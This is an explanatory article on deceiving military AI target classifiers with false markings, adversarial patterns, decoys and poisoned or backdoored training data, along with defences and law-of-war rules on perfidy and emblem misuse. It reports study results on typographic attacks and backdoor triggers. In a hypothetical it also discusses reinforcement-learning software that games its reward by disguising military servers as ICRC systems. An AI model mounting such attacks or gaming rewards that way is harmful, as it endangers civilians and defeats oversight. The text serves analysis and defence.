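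It is unknown whether any model examined an image of the school or recommended it as a target. The Vals AI trials show that some models will mark the school when given older satellite images and asked for targets. But the trials do not reproduce the data, instructions or human checks that American forces used in February, so they cannot settle this question.

If the officials' account of outdated intelligence is right, a classifier that looked only at the building might have repeated the mistake, because a converted barracks can still look like a barracks. A record of when the building became a school, or a recent picture of children in the yard, would have been more useful. According to the final report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, cited in a Völkerrechtsblog analysis of the strike, commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about potential targets.

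## How false markings, altered patterns and poisoned data change the output

An enemy can also deliberately cause a classifier to make mistakes. The simplest way is to use a false marking, an ordinary sign that people can also read, such as another army's painted letter. This takes little knowledge of the software. An adversarial input is a pattern optimised to make a model misclassify an object, usually through experiments on that model or a similar one. Data poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the model learns a false association. It requires some access to the data, the labels or an earlier version of the model.

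### False markings and misleading words

A false marking works because the model relies on the real one. In the earlier example, where 95% of enemy vehicles and 2% of the others carried a painted sign, a model that used only the sign would give any vehicle with it a 98% probability of being an enemy, and any vehicle without it about 5%. Painting the sign on a farmer's truck would raise its score from 5% to 98%, and an enemy crew could lower its score from 98% to 5% by painting over the sign. Neither change causes unusual activity in the network. The false sign activates the same features as a genuine one, so a program that screens for abnormal images would not detect it.

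Most classifiers also use other features, which should weaken the effect. The best measurements come from research on how written words affect vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, a widely used family of these models, converts an image and each possible label into lists of numbers and chooses the label whose numbers best match the image's. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of misleading stickers and household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing how a written word could override the object in the picture.

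For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed hundreds of kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They then made a second version of each of the 1,162 pictures with the writing covered up. The models had to choose between the object and the word when labelling each picture. The visible word reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. The table shows one of these models and four larger ones that can hold a conversation about a picture.

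| Model | Writing covered | Misleading word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Having only two answers to choose from probably made the models more likely to follow the word than they would be with a longer list. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and their successors may do even better. But a small attack drone cannot run a model of that size. Among the CLIP-type models, size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. One network design scored anywhere from 68% to 92% on the pictures with misleading words, depending on its training data.

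*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced how a word written in an image affects a CLIP model's answer. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the word from the numbers at each layer of the model. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. A few attention heads, components that gather information from selected parts of the image, concentrated on the writing and passed that information towards the final answer. In one example, the model assigned a 97% probability to "banana" for a firearm with that word on it. When the researchers stopped those heads from attending to the writing, the probability of "firearm" rose from 3% to 75%.

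Switching off at most about a tenth of the attention heads raised accuracy by up to 22 points on pictures with misleading words and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary pictures. For a target classifier, the bigger drawback would be losing the ability to use genuine writing, such as "ambulance" on a van or "press" on a vest.

In the field, a false marking has to be visible to the sensor. Westerhoff and colleagues found that smaller notes misled the models less, and a word on a truck door may cover only a few pixels in drone video. The word has no effect if the door faces away from the camera. The deceiver also may not know whether the model uses that marking.

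Paint can mislead a model without imitating anything. In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that Russian forces were painting vehicles with vivid stripes that could hide them from Ukrainian AI drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, explained that the stripes make a truck unlike the images in the training data, which is a distribution shift. He expected any particular paint job to work only briefly, presumably because developers can add pictures of it to the training data. The explanation is plausible, but a striped truck that gets through may have done so by luck.

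Decoys apply the same idea to a whole object. Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that Russia mixes armed drones with cheap foam and wooden ones that look similar on radar. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Maurin, who worked in a command post at Pokrovsk and later founded a decoy company, thinks a decoy may fool a classifier at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it. He presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observation.

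### Adversarial inputs

Training adjusts a model's internal values, but an attacker making an adversarial input keeps those values fixed and adjusts the image in small steps to raise the score of a wrong label. The changes can be tiny because their effects add up across many pixels. If changing each of 50,000 pixels raised the score by only 0.0001, the total increase would be 5. On the log-odds scale that many classifiers use internally, that is enough to raise a probability from 8% to 92%.

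Early adversarial patterns often stopped working when the camera moved. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) solved this by optimising a pattern for its average effect over many simulated viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and chose "rifle" at random as the wrong label. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, a standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. The classifier correctly labelled a turtle without the pattern every time. A baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso was less effective, receiving that label in 59 of 100 photographs. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which an enemy would normally lack.

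More recent work is mostly about hiding objects from detectors. In a driving simulator, the pattern in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reduced a detector's average precision on a vehicle from 90% to 2%. Precision was 13% with the camera level with the vehicle, so the pattern worked better from above, where a drone would be. However, the simulated paint had no mud on it, and the designers knew which detector they had to beat.

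In tests with real cameras, distance affected how well printed patterns hid people from detectors. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector in a car failed to detect a person with a printed pattern from about four metres away until the moment of collision, a period of more than two seconds. The study concentrated on close range, where missing a pedestrian is most dangerous in driving, but a drone has to find its target from much farther away. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patterns at distances of up to nine metres. Average precision on people rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres, and the patterns also reduced detection less in brighter light. At 90 metres, the same pattern would cover a hundredth as many pixels as at nine, unless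 the camera zoomed in.

Keeping the model secret gives only partial protection. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes printed patterns meant to work on detectors other than the ones used to design them, and reports that they hid people fairly consistently in real scenes. This kind of attack is easier when armies adapt the same few off-the-shelf detectors. An enemy who recovers a drone with a readable model can design patterns against that model directly.

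Published evidence on military vehicles is thinner. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from a US Army research centre, Yu and Chopra changed the appearance of plastic scale models of a Bradley fighting vehicle and a mortar carrier, and a classifier's performance fell. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, acknowledges in its description of its *SABER* programme that most such attacks have taken place in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that the risk to fielded systems is largely unknown. The programme is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests, so better evidence may come, though DARPA may not publish all of it.

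### Poisoned training data

An attacker can deliberately create a shortcut by poisoning the training data with altered images, wrong labels or both. The model then learns the shortcut through ordinary training. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that gives the attacker more control. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the image, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, cites a number classifier that answered "8" to any digit if one extra pixel appeared in the corner.

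An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If none of 10,000 test images contains the trigger, a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, compares a poisoned model to soldiers secretly trained to rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. Their commander would notice nothing until the squad entered such a room. A state could therefore review a weapon with a poisoned model in good faith and approve it.

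Distance and angle seem to limit a backdoor less than a printed pattern. In *CIS-BA* (2025), backdoored detectors gave the attacker's answer almost 100% of the time in real-world video, and only about 5% less often at extreme angles and longer range. But the experimenters controlled the training, and getting that access is the hard part for an enemy. Kwik lists several openings for an attacker, including public image collections, outsourced labelling and models that someone else has already trained. The Pentagon once used gig workers to label images for a drone project. An attacker could also leave tampered images on the internet and wait for a careless developer to collect them.

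Even an attacker who plants a false association through poisoned training data may not know when or where the army will use the model, and later retraining could weaken the association. But if a force runs the same model on every drone, all of them could have the same backdoor.

Training data can also transfer a weakness unintentionally. Westerhoff and colleagues compared two copies of one network, trained on versions of the same web collection. The copy trained on the unfiltered version scored 89% on pictures with misleading words. The copy trained on data passed through a filter based on OpenAI's CLIP model, which is easily misled by writing, scored 71%. Labelling battlefield footage with a general-purpose model carries a similar risk.

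### Four military aims

In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik describes what a force might gain from deceiving a classifier. The least demanding aim is to avoid detection, because any output other than "soldier" is enough. Soldiers whom an autonomous tank does not recognise can walk up to it and destroy it.

Appearing protected is harder, because the model has to output a particular label, such as "medic" or "Red Cross staff". A false armband could achieve this if the model classifies people with armbands as protected. With an optimised pattern, the soldiers might see that the tank doesn't shoot without knowing whether it labelled them as medics or missed them altogether, which could affect whether the deception is lawful.

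A force might also try to make the enemy's weapons fire on the enemy's own side, for example by poisoning a model so that it labels that side's tanks as hostile. But an army whose drones attacked its own tanks in exercises would soon withdraw the drones, so Kwik expects such an attack to need a backdoor that stays inactive until the attacker triggers it.

The last of the four aims is to redirect fire at civilians. In a fictional story by Kwik, a vendor gives villagers toy turtles with a pattern that the software in an occupying army's sentry guns classifies as rifles. The guns kill dozens of the villagers on their way home from a market, and the public outrage forces the army to withdraw the guns. The real turtle makes the story conceivable, but its makers could experiment on the classifier as much as they liked.

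### Defences and what they miss

Using several sensors is a partial defence, since a painted letter leaves no trace on radar and a wooden decoy may have the wrong temperature. The clothing in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) evaded detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras, from every side and at distances of 2.5 to 20 metres. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA tells its red team to consider effects on more than one sensor. Extra sensors also help little with vehicles like the two FV434s, which may look alike in heat and radar too.

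Developers can also train a model, or a separate filter in front of it, on examples of attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against adversarial patterns. Across 11 undefended detectors, average precision on people was 31%, and the best defence raised it to 77%. They then retrained some defences on a larger collection of attacks and tested them on a pattern outside it. One defence improved from 4% to 71%, but another only from 18% to 22%. Attackers who knew how a defence worked could often get around it.

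One defence that resisted such attackers took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a drone on its final approach. In the tests with printed patterns, it also tended to mistake people for patterns and remove them from the picture. A military system with this fault could erase civilians from the image that a commander uses to estimate the harm of a strike. Two other defences had mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees held only for limited numbers and sizes of pattern, and both defences scored lower than the best ones without guarantees.

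These defences do little against false markings. A letter on a truck door is a normal part of the scene, and a filter that removed it would probably remove genuine emblems too. Retraining on false markings also carries the risk described earlier for misused ambulances. If most trucks with an aid agency's logo in the training data are disguised military trucks, the model may learn to treat the logo as a reason to attack.

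Requiring independent cues to agree can make alerts much more accurate. In the earlier example of the road out of a besieged town, only 28% of the model's alerts were correct. If a second cue had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, requiring both cues would flag about 18 of the 20 military trucks and 2 or 3 of the 980 civilian ones, and 88% of the alerts would be correct. If both cues depended on the same paint, only 28% would still be correct. Independence is hard to establish, particularly when an enemy is trying to fake several cues at once. A force must also decide what to do when the cues disagree. Holding fire protects more civilians, but it lets an enemy escape attack by faking just one cue.

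A human check catches some deceptions much better than others. Anyone who looked at the sentry guns' video would see villagers with toy turtles, but the same person might well accept a false armband, because it is designed for human eyes and gives the operator and the model the same wrong information.

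## When deceiving a classifier breaks the law of war

A false armband and a camouflage net can both stop an armed drone from attacking a soldier, but the law of war treats them differently. Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, which are deceptions that break no rule of the law of war and do not exploit the protections that law gives. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Article 37 prohibits perfidy, Article 38 the improper use of protective emblems, and Article 39 certain uses of enemy and neutral insignia. Lawyers disagree about how the rule on perfidy applies when the deception affects only a machine.

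### What the three articles prohibit

Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a legal analysis of cyber deception from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn, divides the rule into four conditions:

- The deception concerns a protection that the law of war actually provides.
- It invites the enemy to trust in that protection.
- The deceiver intends to betray that trust.
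- An enemy dies, suffers injury or falls into captivity as a result.

The article's examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded, to be a civilian, or to belong to the United Nations or a neutral state.

Hiding is not perfidy because it does not meet the intent condition. A soldier who puts on civilian clothes to slip home through enemy lines is not trying to kill anyone by abusing the enemy's trust. Corn notes in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* that most authorities do not even treat fighting without a uniform as a war crime in itself.

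The harm condition means that a failed attempt is not perfidy either. If a fighter pretends to surrender and then shoots at the enemy but misses, the deception has produced no prohibited result. Corn finds this illogical, because the fighter has abused the enemy's trust whether or not the shot hits, and proposes an offence of attempted perfidy. It is also unclear how directly the deception must cause the harm. For example, a truck with a false marking might get past a drone and deliver shells that kill someone hours later.

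States also disagree about capture. CCDCOE explains that the ICRC considers capturing an enemy by perfidy to be prohibited under customary law, but the United States does not. On either view, damaging property alone is not perfidy, so soldiers who wear false armbands to reach an unmanned armoured vehicle and blow it up have not committed perfidy if nobody gets hurt.

They have still broken Article 38 if the armbands carried a red cross, because the article prohibits any improper use of the protective emblem. That includes any use the law does not expressly authorise, according to *Misuse (of the emblem)* in the ICRC's online casebook. The US Army's field manual gives the example of using a marked hospital as an observation post or a depot, according to the legal reference site Case Matrix Network. A breach requires neither intent to deceive nor a victim, so an ammunition truck marked with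 a red cross breaches the article even if its crew never fires and no enemy sees it.

The rule is this strict because the emblem protects people only while enemies trust it, and every false red cross gives them a reason to doubt it. Enforcement is less strict. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that consultations for an ICRC study found no examples of the responsible authorities stepping in to end misuse at civilian medical facilities.

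Article 38 also prohibits misuse of the white flag and the emblem for cultural property, but only if the misuse is deliberate. Using the United Nations emblem requires that organisation's permission.

Article 39 prohibits any use of a neutral state's flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms in an armed conflict. It also prohibits using those of the enemy during attacks, or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". It makes exceptions for spies and for flags at sea. For enemy insignia, the United States accepts only the ban on use during attacks, and Canada reserves the right in its military manual to use them for the other purposes.

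Posing as the enemy is usually not perfidy, because the law of war does not protect soldiers from their own side, but the point isn't entirely settled. After the Second World War, an American court tried Otto Skorzeny and other German officers for fighting in American uniforms. It acquitted them all without giving reasons, as Case Matrix Network notes.

### The matching crimes

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes some of these violations war crimes but adds conditions. Under the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, misuse of a protective emblem is a crime only if it was for combat purposes and resulted in death or serious injury. The accused must have known that this could happen, and must have known, or should have known, that the use was prohibited. The crime of using enemy insignia has similar conditions and applies only during an attack. Neither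 crime requires that anyone believed the deception.

Treacherous killing or wounding, the crime closest to perfidy, requires that the accused invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons" and then killed or injured "such person or persons". The person deceived and the victim must therefore be the same. Treacherous capture is not an ICC crime. A parallel crime applies in civil wars, where it protects anyone fighting for the other side, according to Case Matrix Network.

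### Applying the rules

The table applies the Protocol to deceptions that a target classifier might meet. It assumes a war between states that are parties to it.

| Deception | Perfidy (Article 37) | Emblems and insignia (Articles 38 and 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage net, or a pattern that hides a vehicle from a detector | No | No breach |
| Foam decoy of a missile launcher | No | No breach |
| Enemy uniform or painted letter during an attack | Usually no | Breach of Article 39 |
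| Enemy uniform or painted letter to protect a retreat | No | Breach of Article 39, though some states read the ban more narrowly |
| Civilian clothes or an aid charity's logo | Only if the deceivers use the enemy's trust to kill, injure or capture | Probably no breach |
| Red cross on an ammunition truck whose crew never fires | No | Breach of Article 38 |
| Red cross on a truck whose crew opens fire and kills | Yes, if the enemy held fire because of the emblem | Breach of Article 38 |
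| Meaningless pattern that makes a model output "medical", followed by a deadly attack | Disputed | Probably no breach |

An aid charity's logo is not a protective emblem, so an army that paints one on a supply truck may breach neither Article 38 nor Article 39. This leaves a gap, because a classifier could learn to spare vehicles with the logo just as it could learn to spare those with a red cross.

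A letter that an army paints on its vehicles probably counts as a military emblem, because soldiers can see it and use it to tell the two sides apart. Passwords and codes do not count. CCDCOE describes a harder case, in which one side hacks the other's electronic map and swaps the symbols for the two armies, so that pilots call off an air strike. Article 39 could be read narrowly, to cover only physical objects such as flags and uniforms, or more broadly, to include symbols on a screen. It would be even harder to apply the article to an optimised pattern that makes a classifier output the wrong army's name, because the deceiver displays no emblem.

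### Whether a machine can be led to believe anything

The dispute in the table's last row is over the wording of Article 37, which defines perfidy as inviting "the confidence of an adversary to lead him to believe" something about protection. In 2024, Kwik preferred to read this as requiring a deceived human, reasoning that a machine only executes its program and cannot be fooled. Perfidy would be easier to find if a human operator had cancelled the strike because they believed the model's output.

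In a hypothetical case from CCDCOE, hackers pose as a medical provider to an enemy commander's wireless insulin pump and make it deliver a fatal overdose. The pump accepts their credentials, but no human decides whether to trust them. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about such cases. Some thought that gaining a computer system's confidence was enough to meet the legal test, while others thought that confidence requires a human.

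In June 2026, White, Kwik and Velenczei argued in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* that induced restraint is enough, which seems to be a change of view for Kwik. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles at dusk that transmits humanitarian transponder codes, moves like an evacuation and matches entries in a register of protected vehicles. One system classifies the convoy as medical and a second withholds fire. The vehicles then release loitering munitions, which kill some of the defenders.

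In their view, the defenders' software relied on the signals in the relevant sense, because the signals caused it to hold back from an otherwise lawful attack. The ban on perfidy exists to keep such signals reliable, and deceiving a machine damages that reliability as much as deceiving a person. To call an act perfidy, they would still require human casualties and deliberate deception by the people who design or operate the deceiving system.

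Their main reason is a "compliance paradox". Suppose that one army's drones spare 99% of vehicles that look medical and another's spare only 50%. An enemy who disguises 100 gun trucks as ambulances will get 99 past the first army's drones and 50 past the second's. If the law allowed this, an army would have a reason to make its drones worse at sparing ambulances, and wounded people in real ambulances would suffer.

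This is a good argument about incentives, but the gap in the law is smaller than it suggests. Article 38 already prohibits the false red cross, whether a person or a drone detects it. If the disguised trucks kill someone, the ICC's emblem crime may apply too, because it does not require that a person be deceived. Article 38 also covers signals that the Protocol provides for, which might include the transponder codes in the scenario. The dispute over belief therefore matters most when the deceivers use no protected sign, such as when they pretend to be civilians, lie on the ground as if wounded, or wear a meaningless pattern.

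The paradox also depends on how a system recognises protection, so better recognition doesn't always make a system easier to deceive. A drone that checks where a vehicle has come from, as well as looking for a red cross, may spare as many real ambulances and fewer fake ones.

At the ICC, the wording of the crime is a more serious obstacle. The deceived person and the victim must be the same, but the defenders who died in the scenario had formed no belief about the convoy. The crime would probably not cover the scenario even if a human operator in a distant command post had believed the classification, because that operator survived. Criminal courts usually interpret offences narrowly, so under White, Kwik and Velenczei's reading, a state may be responsible under the Protocol without anyone being guilty of treacherous killing.

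Their reading could also turn ordinary camouflage into perfidy. Suppose a model labels every person either "soldier" or "civilian". Any pattern that prevents the label "soldier" will then produce "civilian", which is a protected status. Soldiers who wanted only to be hard to see, and then attacked, would have feigned civilian status because of the labels the enemy chose.

White, Kwik and Velenczei can exclude this case because they require the deceiver to aim at a protected status. But that aim is hard to prove when the deceiver cannot see the model's output and knows only that the drone did not fire. They acknowledge that a state could blame the deception on its own system's learning process. Investigators would then need access to the system and its design history.

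White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that deceiving a classifier with a pattern that means nothing to people has much the same effect as using a false emblem, even if people trust the red cross as much as before. Their example is radio noise that sounds random to people but that the enemy's software identifies as a medical convoy. One reason to agree is that an army that had lost soldiers to vehicles labelled "medical" might order its drones to stop sparing anything with that label, including real ambulances.

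Asking what the commander believed may satisfy both sides. A commander who sends out drones programmed to spare ambulances trusts in advance that vehicles that look like ambulances usually are ambulances. Kwik considered a version of this idea in 2024, treating the weapon as an extension of its user's will. This approach fits the words "lead him to believe" better than attributing beliefs to a machine, and it covers false ambulances well. It works less well for the radio noise, because no commander decided to trust it.

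A deceiver could also make a model count dozens of civilians who are not there, so that an attack on a military compound appears disproportionate. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because it endangers no real civilians, but he sees reasonable arguments on both sides.

### Who answers for redirected fire

Other patterns make a weapon fire at people it should not target. In the earlier example of the sentry guns and patterned toy turtles, the army that owns the guns and the people who handed out the toys could each call the other the attacker. This matters because the strictest duties towards civilians, such as verifying the target and weighing civilian harm against military advantage, fall on whoever carries out the attack.

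Kwik proposes a test based on foreseeable harm. A deceiver who could reasonably foresee that the deception would cause death, injury or damage is carrying out an attack through the enemy's weapon and takes on an attacker's duties. Deception intended to get civilians killed is an unlawful attack on civilians and potentially a war crime. The deceiver may try to make the weapon fire on its own side, but has to consider any civilians nearby.

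The test is most useful when the deceiver does not care what the weapon hits. Suppose a force tries to make the enemy waste ammunition by hanging banners that a drone classifies as tanks. The banners would endanger almost nobody in an empty field, but on an apartment block they would foreseeably draw fire onto the residents, so the force would be attacking the residents even if it did not wish to harm them.

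Time and control also affect what a deceiver can foresee. Someone who poisons a model to make it fire more readily may not know where the enemy will use it a month later, and Kwik thinks it unreasonable to expect that person to calculate the civilian harm. A backdoor is more likely to count as an attack because the deceiver chooses when and where to trigger it. A pattern that only hides soldiers normally does not count as an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent.

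This goes further than the Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 restatement of the law. Under the manual, a hacker who chooses an enemy weapon's targets, or who intends it to strike indiscriminately, becomes responsible as an attacker. A hacker who only foresees indiscriminate strikes is not responsible as an attacker, but may still violate more general duties of care. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, similarly sets apart a "parry", which deflects violence from its intended object without choosing a new one.

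During the Second World War, the British sent Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. They presumably wanted to protect military targets, not to destroy English homes. Under Boothby's approach, this would probably count as a parry. Under Kwik's test, the answer would depend on how clearly the British could foresee where the bombs would fall.

Kwik supports the wider test because an army often cannot detect an optimised pattern until its weapon has misfired. If the army alone had an attacker's duties, nobody able to foresee the harm would have to prevent it. This argument is persuasive, but the wider test might discourage a force from testing patterns on a captured enemy drone, because a force that has done so can foresee far more than one that has not. Courts could deal with this by asking what a few simple tests would have revealed.

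The test does not excuse the army that owns the weapon. It must still monitor its systems, protect them against known forms of interference and step in when they endanger civilians. These duties cover only deceptions it could foresee and identify. An army might not be to blame for the first villager its sentry guns shot because of a toy turtle, but leaving the guns switched on after that would be much harder to excuse.

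Even a deceiver who is not carrying out an attack must take constant care to spare civilians, though the full proportionality calculation applies only to attacks. In Kwik's example, the deceiver may not use a pattern that would very obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street.

### Software that learns to imitate protected bodies

An army's software might also misuse an emblem without anyone telling it to. Kwik and Wiese's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) discusses programs that defend military computer networks and choose their own responses to attacks. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries different actions and is rewarded when one works. If it is rewarded for reducing the number of successful attacks, the program may learn that law-abiding enemies rarely attack systems belonging to the ICRC.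 Since it can already create decoys, it might disguise a military server as one of the ICRC's.

Kwik and Wiese describe a hypothetical case, but each step requires only abilities that such programs already have or that developers are working on. The same could happen with camouflage. A program that designs vehicle patterns and receives a reward whenever a captured classifier fails to output "military" might well produce something like a red cross, particularly if that classifier has learned not to label ambulances "military".

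Operators could breach Article 38 without knowing it. The ban on misusing the red cross is absolute, so Kwik and Wiese conclude that it applies whether or not anyone intended or foresaw the misuse, and whether the misuse deceived a person or another program. Unintended misuse of the white flag or the cultural property emblem may be treated differently, because the article prohibits only their deliberate misuse. Individual criminal responsibility would be harder to establish, since the ICC requires death or serious injury and some degree of knowledge.

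Whether the deception is lawful depends on what the software imitates. Posing as a civilian network for purely defensive purposes seems lawful, much like camouflage. Posing as an enemy network would breach the Protocol's wide ban on enemy insignia, but not the narrower rule that applies only during attacks. It is also uncertain what counts as an emblem on a computer network. A red cross on a fake website fairly clearly does, but an internet address or traffic pattern that merely resembles the ICRC's might not.

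Kwik and Wiese suggest using human-supervised training to teach the programs which identities they must not imitate, though combining this with reinforcement learning is technically difficult. For the camouflage program, developers could reject any design that a person or a separate emblem detector recognises as a red cross. That would catch copies of the emblem but not a meaningless pattern that has the same effect on the classifier. Protected organisations could also adopt digital markers that are hard to forge. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) reports progress on one such marker.

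### After the enemy has misused an emblem

An army that discovers guns in a vehicle with a red cross may be able to attack that vehicle. A vehicle that was never an ambulance has no medical protection to lose, but if it was one, the rules on warnings described earlier normally apply. The army is not allowed to treat every other ambulance as a fake. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, so the army must still verify the next vehicle.

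Suppose 40 vehicles with red crosses use a road and 2 of them secretly carry ammunition. If an army ordered its drones to ignore the emblem and attack every armoured or military-looking vehicle, it could hit up to 19 real ambulances for each false one. It could not justify these attacks as retaliation either, because Article 51(6) prohibits reprisals against civilians and the Geneva Conventions prohibit them against the wounded and medical personnel.

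The misuse makes the emblem weaker evidence of protected status, so the army may look more closely than before. It could watch a vehicle for longer, stop it at a checkpoint or ask the hospital whether it is expecting patients.

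## Teaching weapons to recognise protective emblems

Developers may want a classifier to rely on a red cross, even though one that relies on an enemy's painted letter has learned a shortcut. The protective emblem comes in a few fixed designs that mean the same thing to every army, and a weapon that recognises one in time can abort an attack. D'Cunha and Vignati explain that the cross had to be simple partly so that people could reproduce it quickly in wartime. Such a simple shape should also be fairly easy for an image model to learn.

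People also miss emblems. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which attributed the vast majority to human error. The errors included attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen that had reported their positions to the forces that hit them. Most of those attacks were short-notice strikes, which leave crews little time to consult a list of protected sites. A program could check every frame for an emblem, even when the crew is rushed.

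### The 2021 demonstration

Devitt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, on video of a mobile military hospital. It drew boxes around the tents and trucks and separate boxes around the red crosses on them. When a cross's box lies inside a tent's box, a simple program can infer that the tent carries the emblem. They also show a classifier picking out a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands, standing apart from a rifle.

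These examples come without error rates, so readers cannot tell how many emblems the detector missed or how often it mistook something else for a red cross. Devitt and colleagues give no results for night, smoke, long distances or an enemy trying to fool the software, and they warn that a coloured marking may not stand out to an infrared sensor.

Distance limits a weapon's ability to recognise an emblem. Suppose a drone's camera has a 60° field of view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide. From one kilometre away, a red cross one metre across is less than two pixels wide in the image, which no software could recognise. From 100 metres it is about 17 pixels wide, which may be enough, but by then an attacking drone has only seconds to turn away.

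### Why a missing emblem must not count against a vehicle

Devitt and colleagues call their approach "MinAI", for a minimally just machine. The machine is designed to recognise only what it must not attack, so it can veto a strike but never authorise one. A protected object comes under attack only if both the operator and the machine fail to recognise it. If the operator misses 10% of ambulances, the machine misses 20%, and their errors are independent, only 2% of ambulances will be missed by both. If both rely on the same blurred image, their errors will tend to coincide, and the combined figure could be as high as 10%.

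An emblem blocks or delays an attack, but its absence never counts as permission to attack, because the law protects medics whether or not they display one. A single classifier will break this rule if it learns to treat an emblem as a sign of protection and its absence as a sign that a person may be attacked.

Suppose developers train a model to sort armoured vehicles into "protected" and "target". The training set contains 100 ambulances, 90 of them with a visible red cross, and 900 troop carriers with the same hull and no cross. Of the 910 vehicles without a visible cross, 900 are troop carriers, so the model learns to give any such vehicle a 99% probability of being a target. Then an army orders its medics to cover their emblems, and a drone finds 20 ambulances and 20 troop carriers, all without a visible cross. The model labels all 40 as targets with 99% confidence and is wrong about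 the 20 ambulances. Mud on a cross would have a similar effect. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the score for "protected" raises the score for "target".

A separate emblem detector would also find no emblems on those 20 ambulances, but that result would not count as evidence for attacking them. The force would still need positive evidence of military use. This approach discards some information, because an unmarked vehicle is more likely to be a troop carrier if the other side marks all its ambulances. But an attacker usually cannot know whether the medics have covered their emblems.

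The operator also has to follow the rule. Devitt and colleagues describe the detector as a safety net that does not diminish human judgement, but this is true only if operators keep looking as carefully as before. Some will probably read "no emblem found" as clearance to fire. A screen that reported emblems but never their absence would reduce that risk.

The rule's main drawback is that an enemy can exploit it by painting a red cross on a tank. Devitt and colleagues reply that good software would also detect the tank's silhouette, and that the tank would lack an official beacon. The silhouette might expose a tank, but it would make a real armoured ambulance such as the FV434 look just as suspicious. Treating a missing beacon as a sign of fraud would repeat the mistake that the asymmetric rule is meant to prevent.

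A delay is a reasonable compromise for weapons that can wait, such as a drone that can circle for ten minutes while a person checks the vehicle. It is not an option for an artillery shell. Hinck and colleagues point out that even a short pause carries a risk, because a disguised unit could use the time to shoot the weapon down.

### Pass-or-fail tests before deployment

In April 2026 Just Security published a proposal to make emblem recognition compulsory for American targeting software. The article argues that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers and no standard for measuring whether they do. It proposes four changes:

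- The Pentagon's testing offices would require emblem recognition, and a system would fail if it recommended a strike where a protective emblem was present.
- Before deployment, the regional commander would have to confirm that testers had validated the system for local aid groups and civilian conditions.
- The ICRC, possibly with the UN's humanitarian office, would set up a working group on training data and standards.
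- Congress would make the Pentagon disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm, including software that only advises a person.

Teaching weapons to recognise protective emblems would be much cheaper than fitting new equipment to hospitals and missiles, and it could start with the emblems already in use. It would also cover decision-support software, which the treaty proposals in Geneva mostly leave out.

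The article does not set a pass mark, and a small test would prove little. If a system spares all 100 marked vehicles in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 marked vehicles without a single miss, and a separate set for each sensor and range of distances. They would also need to include lawful targets, since a system that never recommended a strike would otherwise pass.

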